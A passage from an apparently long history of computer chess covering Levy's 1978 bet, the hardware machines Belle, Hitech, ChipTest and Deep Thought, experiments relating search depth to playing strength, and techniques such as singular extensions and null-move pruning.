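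About a year later, Seymour Papert of MIT joined the bet against Levy for £250. He offered to bet on five years instead of ten, but Levy declined because he thought that would be unfair to Papert. Ed Kozdrowicki, a chess programmer, added another £250, and around 1974 Michie doubled his share, which brought the total to £1,250. Nobody wrote the terms down, but Levy would win if no program had beaten him in a match by the end of August 1978.

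He became an International Master in 1969 and saw no need to play a formal match until Chess 4.5 began to do well. He then played some two-game matches, including one against the Northwestern program and one against Mac Hack. He recalled winning the first game each time, so there was no need to play the second.

### The match against Chess 4.7

The deciding match, scheduled for six games, began in Toronto on 26 August 1978. Levy sat in a soundproof booth at the Canadian National Exhibition, while the program ran on a Cyber 176 in Minnesota and sent its moves by telephone. Levy needed only a 3–3 tie to win the bet.

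| Game | Levy's colour | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | draw | 64 |
| 2 | Black | Levy won | 37 |
| 3 | White | Levy won | 42 |
| 4 | Black | Chess 4.7 won | 55 |
| 5 | White | Levy won | 43 |

The final score was 3½–1½. The game records in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978* add up to that, and Levy gave the same score in his oral history. Some accounts give 4½–1½, which would require a sixth game, but Levy confirmed that he and the program never played one.

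His plan was to play quietly and carefully and wait for the program to weaken its own position. He had tried something similar in the 1975 exhibition, where he steered the programs away from their stored openings and into closed positions, in which the pieces block one another and short tactics matter less (Creative Computing, 1977). In Toronto he checked each move for tricks that the program might find within the next few moves, and otherwise made moves whose purpose would appear only much later.

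The program's speed explains why this worked. Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence* gives it as 3,000 positions a second, or about 540,000 in three minutes. At its best, alpha-beta must examine about 86,000 final positions to search six plies and 1.5 million to search seven, so the program could search roughly three moves ahead for each side, and further where there were captures. In the third game Levy exchanged queens on move 19. He then took control of an open file with his rooks and advanced a pawn, which stood one square from becoming a queen by move 38. That was too far ahead for the program to detect the danger at move 19.

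The plan went badly wrong in the first game, when Levy played too passively and underestimated a knight sacrifice on move 12. The program got an overwhelming position and was three pawns ahead in the endgame, but failed to win. In a magazine column that autumn, Levy (1978) wrote that it had "tied itself up in knots".

With 2½ points from three games, he decided to see whether he could beat the program at calculation, its main strength. He chose a risky opening in game four, overlooked several moves that the program had found, and lost. In game five he returned to quiet waiting moves and won.

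Levy's score of 70% corresponds to a rating advantage of about 147 points. Without the experiment in game four, he scored 3½ out of 4, which corresponds to 338 points. He estimated his own strength at about 2510 on the US scale and the program's at least 200 points lower. If the program's tournament rating of 2030 was accurate, Levy should have scored about 4.7 points in the five games. The program did better than expected from its rating, though five games are too few to say by how much. Levy wrote that the match had been far harder than he had dreamed possible in 1968, and that a program might be world champion "within a decade or two". He kept offering challenges and didn't lose a match to a program until 1989, 21 years after the party in Edinburgh.

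McCarthy paid up with a cheque and a friendly letter. He said he didn't mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to beat Levy, and that he was sorry the real progress had come from programs that simply searched enormous numbers of positions.

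## Chess machines reach master and grandmaster level, 1980 to 1989

By the late 1970s, the surest way to strengthen a full-width program was to run it on a faster computer. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon, at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, went further and built Belle, a computer that only played chess. In *Belle Chess Hardware*, Condon and Thompson (1988) attributed Belle's advantage to its speed.

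### Belle

Belle went through three versions, which searched about 1,000 positions a second in 1977, 5,000 in 1978 and 160,000 in 1980, according to rival programmer Robert Hyatt in an online forum thread, *Question about Program called Belle*. The 1978 version used circuits to generate moves and evaluate positions, but software still ran the search. In the 1980 version, circuits also ran the alpha-beta search, and a new move generator worked on all 64 squares at once. The machine cost $17,000, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*.

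Belle won the third world computer championship in Linz in 1980 by beating Chaos, a University of Michigan program, in a playoff. Marsland called the playoff perhaps the best evidence so far that searching deeper more than makes up for knowing less about chess, though a single playoff is weak evidence.

Belle was also the first machine to play at master level, a rating of 2200. *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995) dates this to 1982, when Belle was searching about eight plies in the middlegame, but other accounts give 1983. Its best rating was 2203 according to Berliner and 2250 according to LLNL, the Livermore laboratory in California. Regan notes that Cray Blitz, a supercomputer program, earned a provisional rating above 2200 at about the same time.

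### How circuits generate moves

A program running on an ordinary computer finds the legal moves one piece at a time. For a queen, it may check each of eight directions, square by square, until it meets another piece or the edge of the board. Belle's circuits did this for every piece at once. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) describes the method, which Hsu adopted from Belle for his own machines.

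Each of the 64 squares has a small circuit that stores which piece is there and has wires to the squares a piece could reach from it. Suppose it is White's move. White has a queen on d1, a pawn on e4 and a knight on f3. Black has a queen on d5 and a knight on e5, and the squares between the two queens are empty.

1. Every white piece sends a signal to the squares it attacks. The white queen's signals pass through empty squares until they reach a piece. Black's queen receives signals from the white queen and the pawn, and Black's knight receives one from the white knight.
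2. The circuits pick the most valuable piece under attack, which is Black's queen.
3. The square d5 sends signals back along every route by which a piece could attack it. They reach the white queen and the pawn.
4. The circuits pick the least valuable attacker, the pawn, and the move is pawn takes queen.

If the search needs another move, the generator masks the pawn and repeats the process, which gives queen takes queen. Knight takes knight comes next, and moves to empty squares come last.

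The generator works out every attack on the board to produce one move. Hsu points out that this would be unacceptable in software but takes no extra time in hardware, where circuits process all the squares at once. The order of the moves suits alpha-beta because capturing a valuable piece with a less valuable one often produces a cutoff, so the program doesn't need a second move. Programs also spend at least half their time following captures beyond the nominal depth, so generating captures quickly speeds up a large part of the work.

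### Cray Blitz

Hyatt and Albert Gower, at the University of Southern Mississippi, relied on the fastest general-purpose computers instead. Harry Nelson, a programmer at Livermore, tried their program in 1981 and found it played better than Chess 4.5 but ran more slowly, according to LLNL. He joined the team and began rewriting the program's routines to suit the Cray. After he had rewritten one routine, the program came second to Belle in the 1981 North American championship. After he had rewritten six more, it tied with Belle the next year and lost only on the tiebreak. In 1983 the program, Cray Blitz, won the world championship in New York without losing a game, while Belle finished in a four-way tie for sixth.

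Hyatt, posting as bob in *How fast was the Cray?*, says that Cray Blitz and Belle both searched eight plies in 1983, although Cray Blitz examined 20,000 positions a second and Belle 160,000. One reason he gives is that Belle couldn't search the best move from its transposition table first, so alpha-beta pruned fewer moves. If each ply takes six times as much work as the last, an eightfold difference in speed should be worth about 1.2 plies, and Cray Blitz made that up by searching more efficiently. These are a competitor's recollections, but another poster, in the thread *Question about Program called Belle*, adds that the figure of 160,000 overstates Belle's speed in quiet positions. Belle ran faster when one side was far ahead in material because it then skipped most of the evaluation. Positions per second is therefore a poor way to compare programs of different designs.

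Cray Blitz kept its title in 1986 on a tiebreak after beating Hitech, a newer machine, in the last round. By then it was searching about 100,000 positions a second, and *Chess and supercomputers* (Hyatt and Nelson, 1990) gives a figure of about 200,000.

Sources agree less about Cray Blitz's results against people. In *Cray Blitz*, Hyatt, Gower and Nelson (1988) reported performance ratings at master level. Berliner, who led the Hitech project, wrote that the program had never done much on the human rating scale and blamed its poor chess knowledge. In 1984 it lost a match to Levy 4–0. Hardware failures lost it the second and third games, but Hyatt didn't think it would have won the match without them. Hsu considered the two sides comparable in strength and attributed the score to Levy's skill at exploiting the usual weaknesses of computers.

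### Hitech among human players

Carl Ebeling built the move generator for the chess machine Hitech at Carnegie Mellon University, using 64 chips, one for each square. Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion who also worked there, supplied much of Hitech's chess knowledge as pattern recognisers, which detected particular arrangements of pieces and adjusted the evaluation accordingly.

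Hitech played regularly in human tournaments, so its rating is better founded than that of any earlier machine. *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master* gives these figures:

| Date | US rating |
|---|---|
| October 1985 | 2233 |
| December 1985 | 2301 |
| July 1986 | 2359 |
| July 1988 | 2405 |

The team calculated the last rating itself, but its calculations had never differed from the federation's by more than two points. That rating put Hitech among the top 150 players in the country.

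The July 1988 rating followed the Pennsylvania state championship, which had 46 entrants, eight of them masters. Before the last round the international master Ed Formanek, rated 2485, had won all four games and needed only a draw. Hitech, half a point behind, had to win with the black pieces. It won a pawn, but Berliner judged that Formanek should still have drawn. On move 37 Formanek allowed an exchange of queens and rooks, which let Black's king join the attack, and Hitech won the endgame 40 moves later. Hitech had also finished first in 1987, but people then argued over whether a computer could hold the title. The 1988 rules explicitly allowed this but denied Hitech the $400 prize and the trophy, so Formanek gave it his own trophy.

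Berliner also listed the machine's results since August 1987 by class of opponent:

| Opponents | Hitech's score |
|---|---|
| below 2200 | 15–0 |
| masters, 2200 to 2399 | 14½–6½ |
| senior masters, 2400 to 2499 | 3–1 |
| top 50 in the United States | 1–7 |
| foreign players | 2½–1½ |

Hitech's performance rating over the 48 US games was 2440. Its 69% score against masters fits that well, since the rating formula also gives about 2440 if those opponents averaged 2300. But if the top 50 players averaged 2550, a machine rated 2440 should have scored nearly three points in eight games against them, and Hitech scored one. Berliner argued that Hitech fell short because players rated above 2500 could calculate further ahead. That is plausible, but eight games are too few to confirm it. Assuming no draws, a machine rated 2440 would score one point or less in about one in six such sets of games.

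### Opponents who refuse and opponents who prepare

Players treated Hitech differently from other opponents with the same rating. Berliner says that much of its rise to a rating of 2359 came from early opponents who threw away winning positions because they didn't take the machine seriously. By 1988, about a third of players were using their right to refuse a game against a computer. Of those who did play, about 80% seemed well prepared, and some told the team that they had collected and studied every Hitech game they could find.

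The Elo formula accounts for an opponent's rating but not for any special skill or care against computers. Hitech's gain of 126 points in the nine months to July 1986 therefore probably overstates its improvement, while its gain of 104 points between December 1985 and July 1988 probably understates its improvement over that period. If studying Hitech's games made a player 50 points stronger against it, and 80% of opponents had studied them, its rating would settle about 40 points too low. Players also prepare for human opponents, but a human can change habits during a tournament, whereas Hitech kept the same weakness until someone fixed it.

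The effect of the refusals on Hitech's rating is harder to judge, because Berliner doesn't say who refused. If they were mostly players who did badly against computers, Hitech was left with unusually difficult opponents and its rating was too low. If they were mostly players who would have beaten it, its rating was too high. Another reason he gives for the slow progress after 1985 is that rebuilding the pattern recognisers took about a year.

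### ChipTest

In June 1985 Feng-hsiung Hsu, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon who was not part of Berliner's group, decided he could fit a whole move generator on one chip. He started from Belle's design, which stored a record of the moves already tried at each level of the search. Hsu's chip saved space by working these out again from the last move tried. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) reports that the chip had 35,925 transistors, took six months to design and could process up to two million moves a second, ten times as many as Hitech's 64 chips.

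Thomas Anantharaman, another student, connected the move generator chip to a simple chess program he had written. The program then ran about five times faster, but it still examined only 50,000 positions a second because the workstation did everything else. He and Hsu decided to enter the 1986 North American championship, seven weeks away, and recruited Murray Campbell and Andreas Nowatzyk. To save time, Hsu designed search circuits that ignored castling and repeated positions. The workstation searched the first few plies, where it could take both into account, and the circuits searched the rest. The team built the machine, ChipTest, from parts worth at most $1,000, and it won half the possible points in the tournament.

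A year later ChipTest was searching 400,000 to 500,000 positions a second. It won every game in the 1987 championship and beat Cray Blitz, the world champion.

### Singular extensions

ChipTest had also gained a new search method. At the 1986 championship, two other programs, Bebe and Lachex, had entered a long sequence in which each side had only one good move at a time. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Singular Extensions* records that neither program's search showed who would come out ahead until the end of the sequence, when both showed that Bebe was lost. Hsu concluded that Lachex had been lucky. He proposed that a program should search further along any line where its search finds only one good reply.

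To recognise such a reply, the program sets a threshold some way below the score of the best move. It then runs a shallower search on each of the other moves to see whether any reaches the threshold. If none does, the best move is "singular", and the program searches it again to a greater depth. The method needs no knowledge of chess because it only compares scores.

Hsu and his colleagues gave the example of a trapped bishop. Suppose a program playing Black searches six plies and counts a bishop as 3 points. It treats a move as singular if the move scores at least 1 point better than every alternative, and it adds one ply to the search for each singular move. White attacks the bishop at plies 1, 3 and 5, and each time the bishop has only one safe square.

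| Ply | Black's reply | Score for Black | Best alternative | Search now extends to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | bishop moves to its only safe square | 0 | −3 | ply 7 |
| 4 | bishop moves to its only safe square | 0 | −3 | ply 8 |
| 6 | bishop moves to its only safe square | 0 | −3 | ply 9 |

An ordinary six-ply search stops after the third escape and scores the position as level. The extended search continues for three more plies. White attacks again at ply 7, the bishop has nowhere to go at ply 8, and White takes it at ply 9. The line's score drops to −3, so Black can avoid that line in time. In one game, the method let the machine announce a checkmate within 19 moves, which shocked the master it was playing.

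How much strength singular extensions added is uncertain. Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu (1988) argued that they contributed more to ChipTest's 1987 title than its speed did. But the machine had become eight to ten times faster since the previous championship, and the team had fixed its faults, so the tournament result can't show how much each change contributed. In a newsgroup discussion, moreland (1998) quoted a second-hand report that Anantharaman found in 1990 that the extensions gave no net gain, because the time spent testing for singular moves cancelled out their benefit.

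### Deep Thought

With about $5,000 from Hsu's adviser, the students built a successor, Deep Thought, on a single circuit board holding 250 chips. From August 1988 it searched 750,000 positions a second. The students expected a machine a thousand times faster to search 14 or 15 plies. A thousandfold gain in speed adds just under four plies, which implies that Deep Thought searched 10 or 11.

They also had a computer set most of the weights in the evaluation function, about 120 of them. Nowatzyk assumed that the position after a master's move was usually better than the positions after the moves the master rejected. The computer took a few days to calculate the weights that best fitted this assumption across 900 master games. These weights were about as good as the hand-set ones in Hitech and Cray Blitz, but the team thought the best commercial chess computers still evaluated positions better.

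Regan checked these machines' ratings without relying on who won. He compared their moves with the choices of Rybka, a much stronger later engine, and converted the quality of the moves into a rating. The search depths for Hitech and ChipTest in the table are estimates based on their speeds.

| Machine | Positions per second | Depth in plies | US rating | Regan's estimate, with year of the games |
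|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belle | 160,000 | 8 | 2203 | 2180 ± 300 (1983) |
| Cray Blitz | 20,000 | 8 | above 2200, provisional | 2265 ± 350 (1983) |
| Hitech | 120,000 | about 8 | 2405 | 2495 ± 270 (1988) |
| ChipTest | 400,000–500,000 | about 10 | – | 2540 ± 285 (1989) |
| Deep Thought | 750,000 | 10 or 11 | 2552 | 2780 ± 230 (1988) |

Most of Regan's ranges overlap, though Deep Thought's lies entirely above Belle's. Hitech was rated about 200 points above Belle while examining fewer positions a second, so speed doesn't explain the difference. Hsu and colleagues wrote in 1995 that both Hitech and Deep Thought played well above the level predicted for their speed by experiments in which Belle played itself. They suggested that selective extensions helped, and that deep searches may need different chess knowledge in the evaluation function.

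### Larsen, Kasparov and Levy

In January 1988 a journalist asked Kasparov whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000. "No way," he replied. Ten months later, at a tournament in Long Beach, California, Deep Thought beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title. It scored 6½ out of 8 and tied for first with the grandmaster Tony Miles, who received the $10,000 prize because machines weren't eligible. Computers had beaten grandmasters before, but a 1977 win came in a game with five minutes per player, and Arnold Denker, who lost a match to Hitech in September 1988, was 74 and rated only about 2300.

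Deep Thought's results by the summer of 1990 put it at or close to the level of an ordinary grandmaster. Its US rating that year was 2552, just short of the grandmaster mark of 2500 on FIDE's scale, which equals about 2570 on the US scale under Glickman and Doan's modern conversion. Its performance over 25 consecutive games was above 2650, which won the team a prize for the first machine to perform at grandmaster level. In tournament games it had scored 50% in ten against grandmasters and 86% in 14 against international masters, though a rating estimated from ten games is uncertain by about 200 points either way.

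In October 1989 Kasparov played two games in New York against an experimental six-processor version of Deep Thought, which could search more than two million positions a second, and won both easily. He was rated about 350 points higher, so Deep Thought's expected score under the rating formula was only a quarter of a point from the two games. Kasparov had also studied the machine's earlier games, and Hsu, Campbell and Hoane guessed that this could have been worth another 200 points to him.

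Two months later Levy played a four-game match in London against Deep Thought, which was running in Pittsburgh, and lost every game. In 1978 his slow plans had extended beyond the search depth of Chess 4.7, but Deep Thought searched several plies deeper, and further still in forced lines. Levy may also have been playing less well. Regan estimates from Levy's moves that he played at a rating of 2280 ± 415 in the 1978 match and 1820 ± 560 in the 1989 one. The ranges overlap, so the decline isn't certain, but the 4–0 score probably exaggerates how much machines had improved in those eleven years.

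## Search depth and playing strength: the experiments and forecasts of 1978 to 1990

From Chess 4.6 to Deep Thought, chess programs improved largely by searching deeper, and programmers wanted to know how many rating points each extra ply added. If the gain per ply stayed constant, they could calculate how fast a machine had to be to beat the world champion, but if it shrank with depth, speed alone might never be enough.

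### Newborn's rule

According to Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, Gillogly and Newborn independently made the earliest attempts to relate search to playing strength in 1978. Gillogly plotted playing strength against computing power. Newborn compared the number of positions different programs could search in three minutes with their tournament results. This work led to a rule of thumb that doubling the speed of a full-width program adds about 100 rating points.

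Newborn's rule was based on comparisons between different programs, which differed in more than speed. If the faster programs also had better evaluation functions, the rule overstated how much speed added to playing strength.

### Belle against Belle

Thompson got round this by having Belle play a copy of itself that searched one ply deeper. He ran five matches of 20 games, from three plies against four up to seven against eight. The three-ply version scored 4 out of 20 against the four-ply version, a gap of 241 rating points. The four-ply version scored 5½ against the five-ply version, a gap of 168. The gain averaged 246 points per ply over the five matches, and it didn't shrink with depth.

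For a second experiment with Condon, Thompson used six versions, searching four to nine plies, and each played 20 games against every other, for a total of 300 games. The average gain was 217 points per ply, and this time the deeper versions gained less from each extra ply. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, cites a summary in which Levy and Newborn put the gain at around 200 points per ply for ratings between 1400 and 2000, and said it was smaller above 2000 or beyond about seven plies.

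Condon and Thompson compared their results with Newborn's rule that each doubling of speed adds 100 rating points. They assumed that each extra ply multiplies the work by 5.5, or about 2 to the power 2.46. Searching one ply deeper therefore takes roughly two and a half doublings of speed, which should add about 250 points. The prediction held between four and six plies, the range of the programs Newborn had studied. At greater depths, Belle's rating rose more slowly than predicted.

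### Why the gains were uncertain

Self-play tends to exaggerate the value of an extra ply. Both versions of Belle have the same evaluation function, so the shallower one has no extra knowledge to offset its shallower search. Human opponents and other programmers' programs have different strengths and weaknesses, and those differences decide many games.

Ratings earned against people suggest a smaller gain. Between Chess 4.7 in 1978 and Deep Thought in 1990, speed rose from 3,000 positions a second to 750,000, which is about eight doublings, or three plies. Newborn's rule predicts a gain of about 800 points. Ratings actually rose by 522 points, from 2030 to 2552, or about 170 per ply, and even that figure includes the gains from better software. Levy and Newborn made a similar comparison for 1978 to 1989, got 200 points per ply, and took it as support for the Belle result. Grace objects that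 this would leave almost no room for software progress in those eleven years, which seems implausible.

Thompson's matches were also short. If a player scores a fraction w of the points in n games, the standard error of that score is about √(w(1 − w)/n). The five-ply version scored 14½ out of 20 against the four-ply version, so w is 0.725 and the standard error is 0.10. The 95% range for its true score is 53% to 92%, so the extra ply could have added anywhere from 20 to 430 rating points. Pooling all 100 games narrows the range for the average gain to about 170 to 350 rating points, but it can't show whether the gain changes with depth.

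Heinz estimated that an experiment would need at least 1,000 games per match to detect a shrinking gain, and none of the earlier ones had come close at every depth. Using the commercial program Fritz 6 on ordinary PCs, Heinz then ran one that was large enough. Haworth, in *Self-Play*, gives the completed results, with 3,000 games in each match:

| Depths in plies | Deeper version won | Drawn | Deeper version lost | Rating gain |
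|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56% | 31% | 13% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 55% | 36% | 10% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 49% | 40% | 11% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 48% | 41% | 11% | 134 |
| 10 against 9 | 42% | 48% | 10% | 115 |
| 11 against 10 | 37% | 51% | 12% | 92 |
| 12 against 11 | 35% | 53% | 12% | 84 |

The gain from searching deeper halves between the seventh ply and the twelfth. As depth increases, the deeper version wins less and draws more, but loses about as often. Condon and Thompson were probably right that the returns diminish, although 300 games were too few to prove it. Fritz is only one program, and the gain may shrink at a different rate in others.

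In 1985 Newborn tried a method that needed no games. He had Belle search 447 positions to 11 plies and recorded how often each extra ply changed its choice of move. He assumed that the new choice was usually better, and his results agreed closely with Thompson's. But when Hyatt and Newborn repeated the experiment in 1997 with Hyatt's program Crafty, Crafty still changed its choice in 15% to 17% of positions at every depth from 9 to 14 plies. Fritz's gain from each extra ply fell by more than a third between the ninth ply and the twelfth, so if the two programs are alike, many of Crafty's new choices were at most slightly better than the old ones.

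### The Bratko-Kopec test

Self-play measures a program only against itself. In 1982 Ivan Bratko and Danny Kopec published a test of 24 positions that both people and programs could take, with two minutes for each position. According to Kopec Chess Services' *Test Information*, subjects name up to four moves in order of preference and earn a full point if the best move comes first, half a point if second, a third if third and a quarter if fourth.

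Bratko and Kopec gave the test to players in six rating classes, from below 1600 to above 2400. Regan reports that scores ranged from 2 correct answers to 21 and rose with rating, so a program's score could be used to estimate its rating on the human scale. The programs' scores broadly agreed with their ratings, which Bratko and Kopec's paper listed as 2150 for Belle, 2050 for Chess 4.9 and 1900 or less for the others. The test can give only a rough estimate, though, because one position corresponds to about 50 rating points in a conversion table published in 1986, where four points of score cover the range from 2000 to 2199.

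Half of the positions in the Bratko-Kopec test are tactical, and the other half are "lever" positions, which test whether the player can find the right plan for the pawns. Benn and Kopec later gave the test to six commercial programs for *The Bratko-Kopec Test Recalibrated*, and all six did better on tactics. M Chess, the highest scorer, got 12 out of 12 on the tactical positions and 3 on the levers, while Sargon IV, the lowest, got 7 and 4. M Chess was stronger only at tactics, where deeper search helps most.

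The test's twenty-four positions are a tiny sample of chess, and by then programmers might have tuned their programs to them. The test rated M Chess at about 2300 and the Swedish rating list rated it at 2127, although both ranked the programs in the same order. A deep enough search can also solve some of the lever positions. According to Regan, the much later engine Stockfish 8 settles on the right move in the one Bratko and Kopec considered hardest when it reaches a nominal depth of 26 plies.

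### Speed or knowledge

The builders of the two leading machines disagreed about whether programs needed more chess knowledge or just faster search. In May 1990 Hitech had the best result at a Dutch tournament in which 14 computers played 14 people. It beat the grandmaster David Bronstein, who had drawn a world championship match in 1951. Berliner (1990) announced the result online in *Aegon Tournament 1990; Hitech best overall* and pointed out that Hitech's rating had risen from 2150 in 1985 to 2413 without faster hardware. He credited the chess knowledge his team had added.

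Hsu replied that a rating of 2413 was roughly what Hitech's speed alone would predict. Berliner answered that commercial programs, which ran at a tenth of Hitech's speed or less, should then be rated around 2100, and that they did better because of their chess knowledge. Hsu agreed that they had something both Hitech and Deep Thought lacked. He estimated their advantage at about 300 rating points at equal speed, assuming a sixfold loss of speed lowers a rating by 200. He still believed speed alone would be enough to reach the top, but didn't think it should be the only emphasis.

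Berliner had the stronger argument in this exchange. If commercial programs were 300 points stronger at the same speed, better software added about as much strength as a 15-fold increase in speed. That doesn't refute Hsu's belief that a fast enough machine could do without better software.

### Three forecasts

Berliner forecast in *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master* (1988) that a computer would be world champion by 1998 if ratings kept rising at the same rate. The best computer rating had risen 965 points in 22 years, from 1440 for Mac Hack to 2405 for Hitech, or roughly 45 points a year. He warned that progress had been uneven and that the very best players would keep finding weaknesses until programmers had fixed most of the gaps in the machines' knowledge.

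In 1990 Berliner, Gordon Goetsch, Murray Campbell and Carl Ebeling were more pessimistic about what speed could achieve. They had run a self-play experiment with Hitech and Lotech, a version of Hitech with less chess knowledge. Each program played at six search depths, from four to nine plies, and each of the resulting twelve versions played 16 games against every other. Regan quotes their conclusion that deeper search without more knowledge would not produce world championship chess "in any foreseeable time". They argued that a small increase in depth couldn't make up for a large gap in knowledge.

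Their averages fit this rather badly. Hitech gained 195 rating points per ply and Lotech 232, so Lotech, which had less chess knowledge, was catching up as both searched deeper. But each pairing played only 16 games, so the difference could be due to chance.

Hsu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in the same year, and Campbell co-wrote both papers. They planned a machine with 1,000 chess chips that would examine a billion positions a second, over 1,000 times as many as Deep Thought. That speed-up adds just under four plies, or nearly 800 points at 200 points per ply. Deep Thought performed at about 2600, so they forecast 3400 for the new machine, which would search 14 or 15 plies. That was 500 points above Kasparov's highest rating. They expected speed alone to make the machine a serious challenger, and thought that with other improvements it might win "perhaps as soon as 1992".

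Pierre Nolot, who wrote a commentary for the French edition of the article, asked why the team predicted only a serious challenge to Kasparov when a machine rated 3400 would take about 24 points out of 25 from him. Alliot (1990) translated this objection in *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American (long)*. Hsu answered in the same thread that the rating came from "simple minded extrapolation" and that the team had reservations about it. Kasparov granted that such a machine might beat ordinary grandmasters, but not Karpov or himself.

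### How the forecasts turned out

Berliner's 1988 forecast came closest. Deep Blue, the machine that grew out of Hsu's plan, beat Kasparov 3½–2½ in 1997, a year before Berliner's date. Ten more years at 45 points a year would have taken the best machine's rating from 2405 to 2855. Regan estimated Deep Blue's rating at 2850 ± 190 from the quality of its moves in that match.

The forecast was partly lucky, because it depended on which of Mac Hack's many ratings Berliner started from. With the first official rating, 1239, the same method gives late 1996, and with the often-quoted 1640 it gives 2001. Berliner also had no explanation for why the rate should continue. The 965 points had come from faster computers, custom hardware and better programs, and further improvements were not guaranteed to add 45 points a year.

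Hsu and colleagues were right that a much faster machine of the same general kind would beat the champion, but wrong about the date and the margin. The team had hoped to win in 1992, but in *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, Hsu dates the serious work on the new chip to that year and the first finished version to 1995. A 500-point rating lead should have produced a score of about 5.7 out of 6. Deep Blue's score corresponds to a lead of about 60 points, though six games are a small sample.

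Much of the overestimate probably came from assuming that each extra ply would keep adding 200 points. Fritz gained only 84 points from its twelfth ply. If the new machine had gained that much from each of its four extra plies, the forecast would have been about 2940. Moravec's 1998 chart shows a similar flattening. Ratings rise in a straight line with depth up to Deep Thought's successor, at 11 plies and nearly 2700, but Deep Blue, at 13 plies, falls well below the line.

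The pessimistic 1990 forecast is harder to judge because it was conditional. Berliner and his co-authors ruled out a champion that searched deeper without more chess knowledge, and Deep Blue's builders improved its evaluation function as well as its speed. Regan places the outcome between the two 1990 projections. In a 2005 interview, Thompson recalled that his rough calculations in the early 1980s showed a program would compete for the world title at 12 or 13 plies. That agrees well with Moravec's figure for Deep Blue, but Thompson was speaking eight years after the match.

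## Home computers against custom chess hardware, 1977 to 1996

The commercial programs that Hsu judged 300 points stronger than Deep Thought at equal speed grew out of a hobby market. In December 1976 Peter Jennings of Toronto released Microchess for the KIM-1, a hobbyist's computer with about 1 kB of memory. The program looked at most three plies ahead and played at an estimated rating of 1100. Early buyers paid $10 for a printed listing and typed it in themselves. Microchess had sold 50,000 copies by 1979, and Jennings later thought people liked it partly because they could beat it.

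In 1977 Fidelity Electronics released the Chess Challenger, the first "dedicated" machine, a small computer sold only for playing chess. Novag and the makers of the Mephisto machines soon competed with it. Dan and Kathe Spracklen wrote Sargon for home computers. In 1978 it beat AWIT, which ran on a six-million-dollar mainframe, according to the Computer History Museum's *Micros Become Masters*. AWIT was a selective program with an uneven record, so its loss probably reflects its software more than mainframes in general. The museum puts Sargon's 1980 rating at 1736 on a Z80 processor.

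From 1984 the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) provided a steadier measure by playing programs against one another at 40 moves in two hours. These are some of its year-end leaders:

| Year | Swedish rating | Program or machine | Processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 1631 | Novag Super Constellation | 6502 at 4 MHz |
| 1985 | 1827 | Mephisto Amsterdam | 68000 at 12 MHz |
| 1987 | 1923 | Mephisto Dallas | 68020 at 14 MHz |
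| 1990 | 2138 | Mephisto Portorose | 68030 at 36 MHz |
| 1992 | 2174 | ChessMachine Schröder 3.0 | ARM2 at 30 MHz |
| 1993 | 2235 | Mephisto Genius 2.0 | 486 at 50–66 MHz |
| 1995 | 2306 | MChess Pro 5.0 | Pentium at 90 MHz |
| 1996 | 2337 | Rebel 8.0 | Pentium at 90 MHz |

The top rating rose 706 points in twelve years, or 59 a year, compared with the 45 a year that Berliner had calculated for the best machines of any kind. The absolute level of the ratings is less certain than their rise. A mid-1980s article on schaakcomputers.nl gives the Super Constellation an official rating of 2018, nearly 400 points above the Swedish figure, though it adds that the machine's rating seemed to be in the 1900s to anyone used to playing computers.

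### Null-move pruning

Around 1990 programmers found a way to search several plies deeper on the same processor. Don Beal, a London computer scientist, published the idea in 1989, and Goetsch and Campbell tested it the next year. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu (2008), in *Verified Null-Move Pruning*, describe how it works. Suppose White is to move, the program has eight plies left to search, and Black already has a line elsewhere that holds White to +1. If White can get +1 or more here, Black will avoid this position, and the program can stop searching it. The program looks for a cheap way to establish that:

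1. It lets White pass, so that Black moves twice in a row. The rules of chess forbid this, but the program is only testing the position.
2. It searches the result to a reduced depth, typically two plies less than usual. After the pass seven plies would remain, so it searches five.
3. If White still scores +1 or more, the program assumes that a real move would do at least as well, and it stops searching the position.
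4. If White scores less, it goes back and searches White's real moves in the normal way.

If each ply multiplies the work by six, a five-ply search takes about 1/216 of the work of an eight-ply search. The test therefore adds very little work when it fails and saves nearly all of the eight-ply search when it succeeds. The program skips the test when White is in check, because passing would let Black capture the king, and it never allows two passes in a row.

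Bernstein's program had also thrown moves away, but it did so by rule of thumb. The null move relies on a search, so it notices most of the tactics that a rule of thumb would miss. It doesn't notice all of them. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu searched 138 tactical positions with different depth reductions:

| Reduction | Nodes at 9 plies | Solved | Nodes at 10 plies | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ply | 1.65 billion | 64 | 11.04 billion | 71 |
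| 2 plies | 0.60 billion | 62 | 1.89 billion | 66 |
| 3 plies | 0.27 billion | 53 | 0.86 billion | 65 |

With a reduction of two, the program searched ten plies with only 15% more work than nine plies took with a reduction of one, and it solved two more positions. But in 434 positions with a forced checkmate in four moves, an eight-ply search found 433 mates with a reduction of one and only 385 with a reduction of two, because the shallower test missed some of the threats.

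The null-move test fails completely in zugzwang, a position in which every legal move makes things worse. Suppose White has a king on d5 and a pawn on e4, and Black has a king on f4 and a pawn on e5. Each king guards its own pawn and attacks the other. Whoever has to move must abandon a pawn and loses the game. If White passes on its turn, Black has to move and White wins, so the test scores a lost position as a win. Such positions are rare while many pieces remain, and programs usually switch the test off in endings with only kings and pawns. In Othello, where zugzwang matters more, programmers avoid null moves or use them differently, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs.

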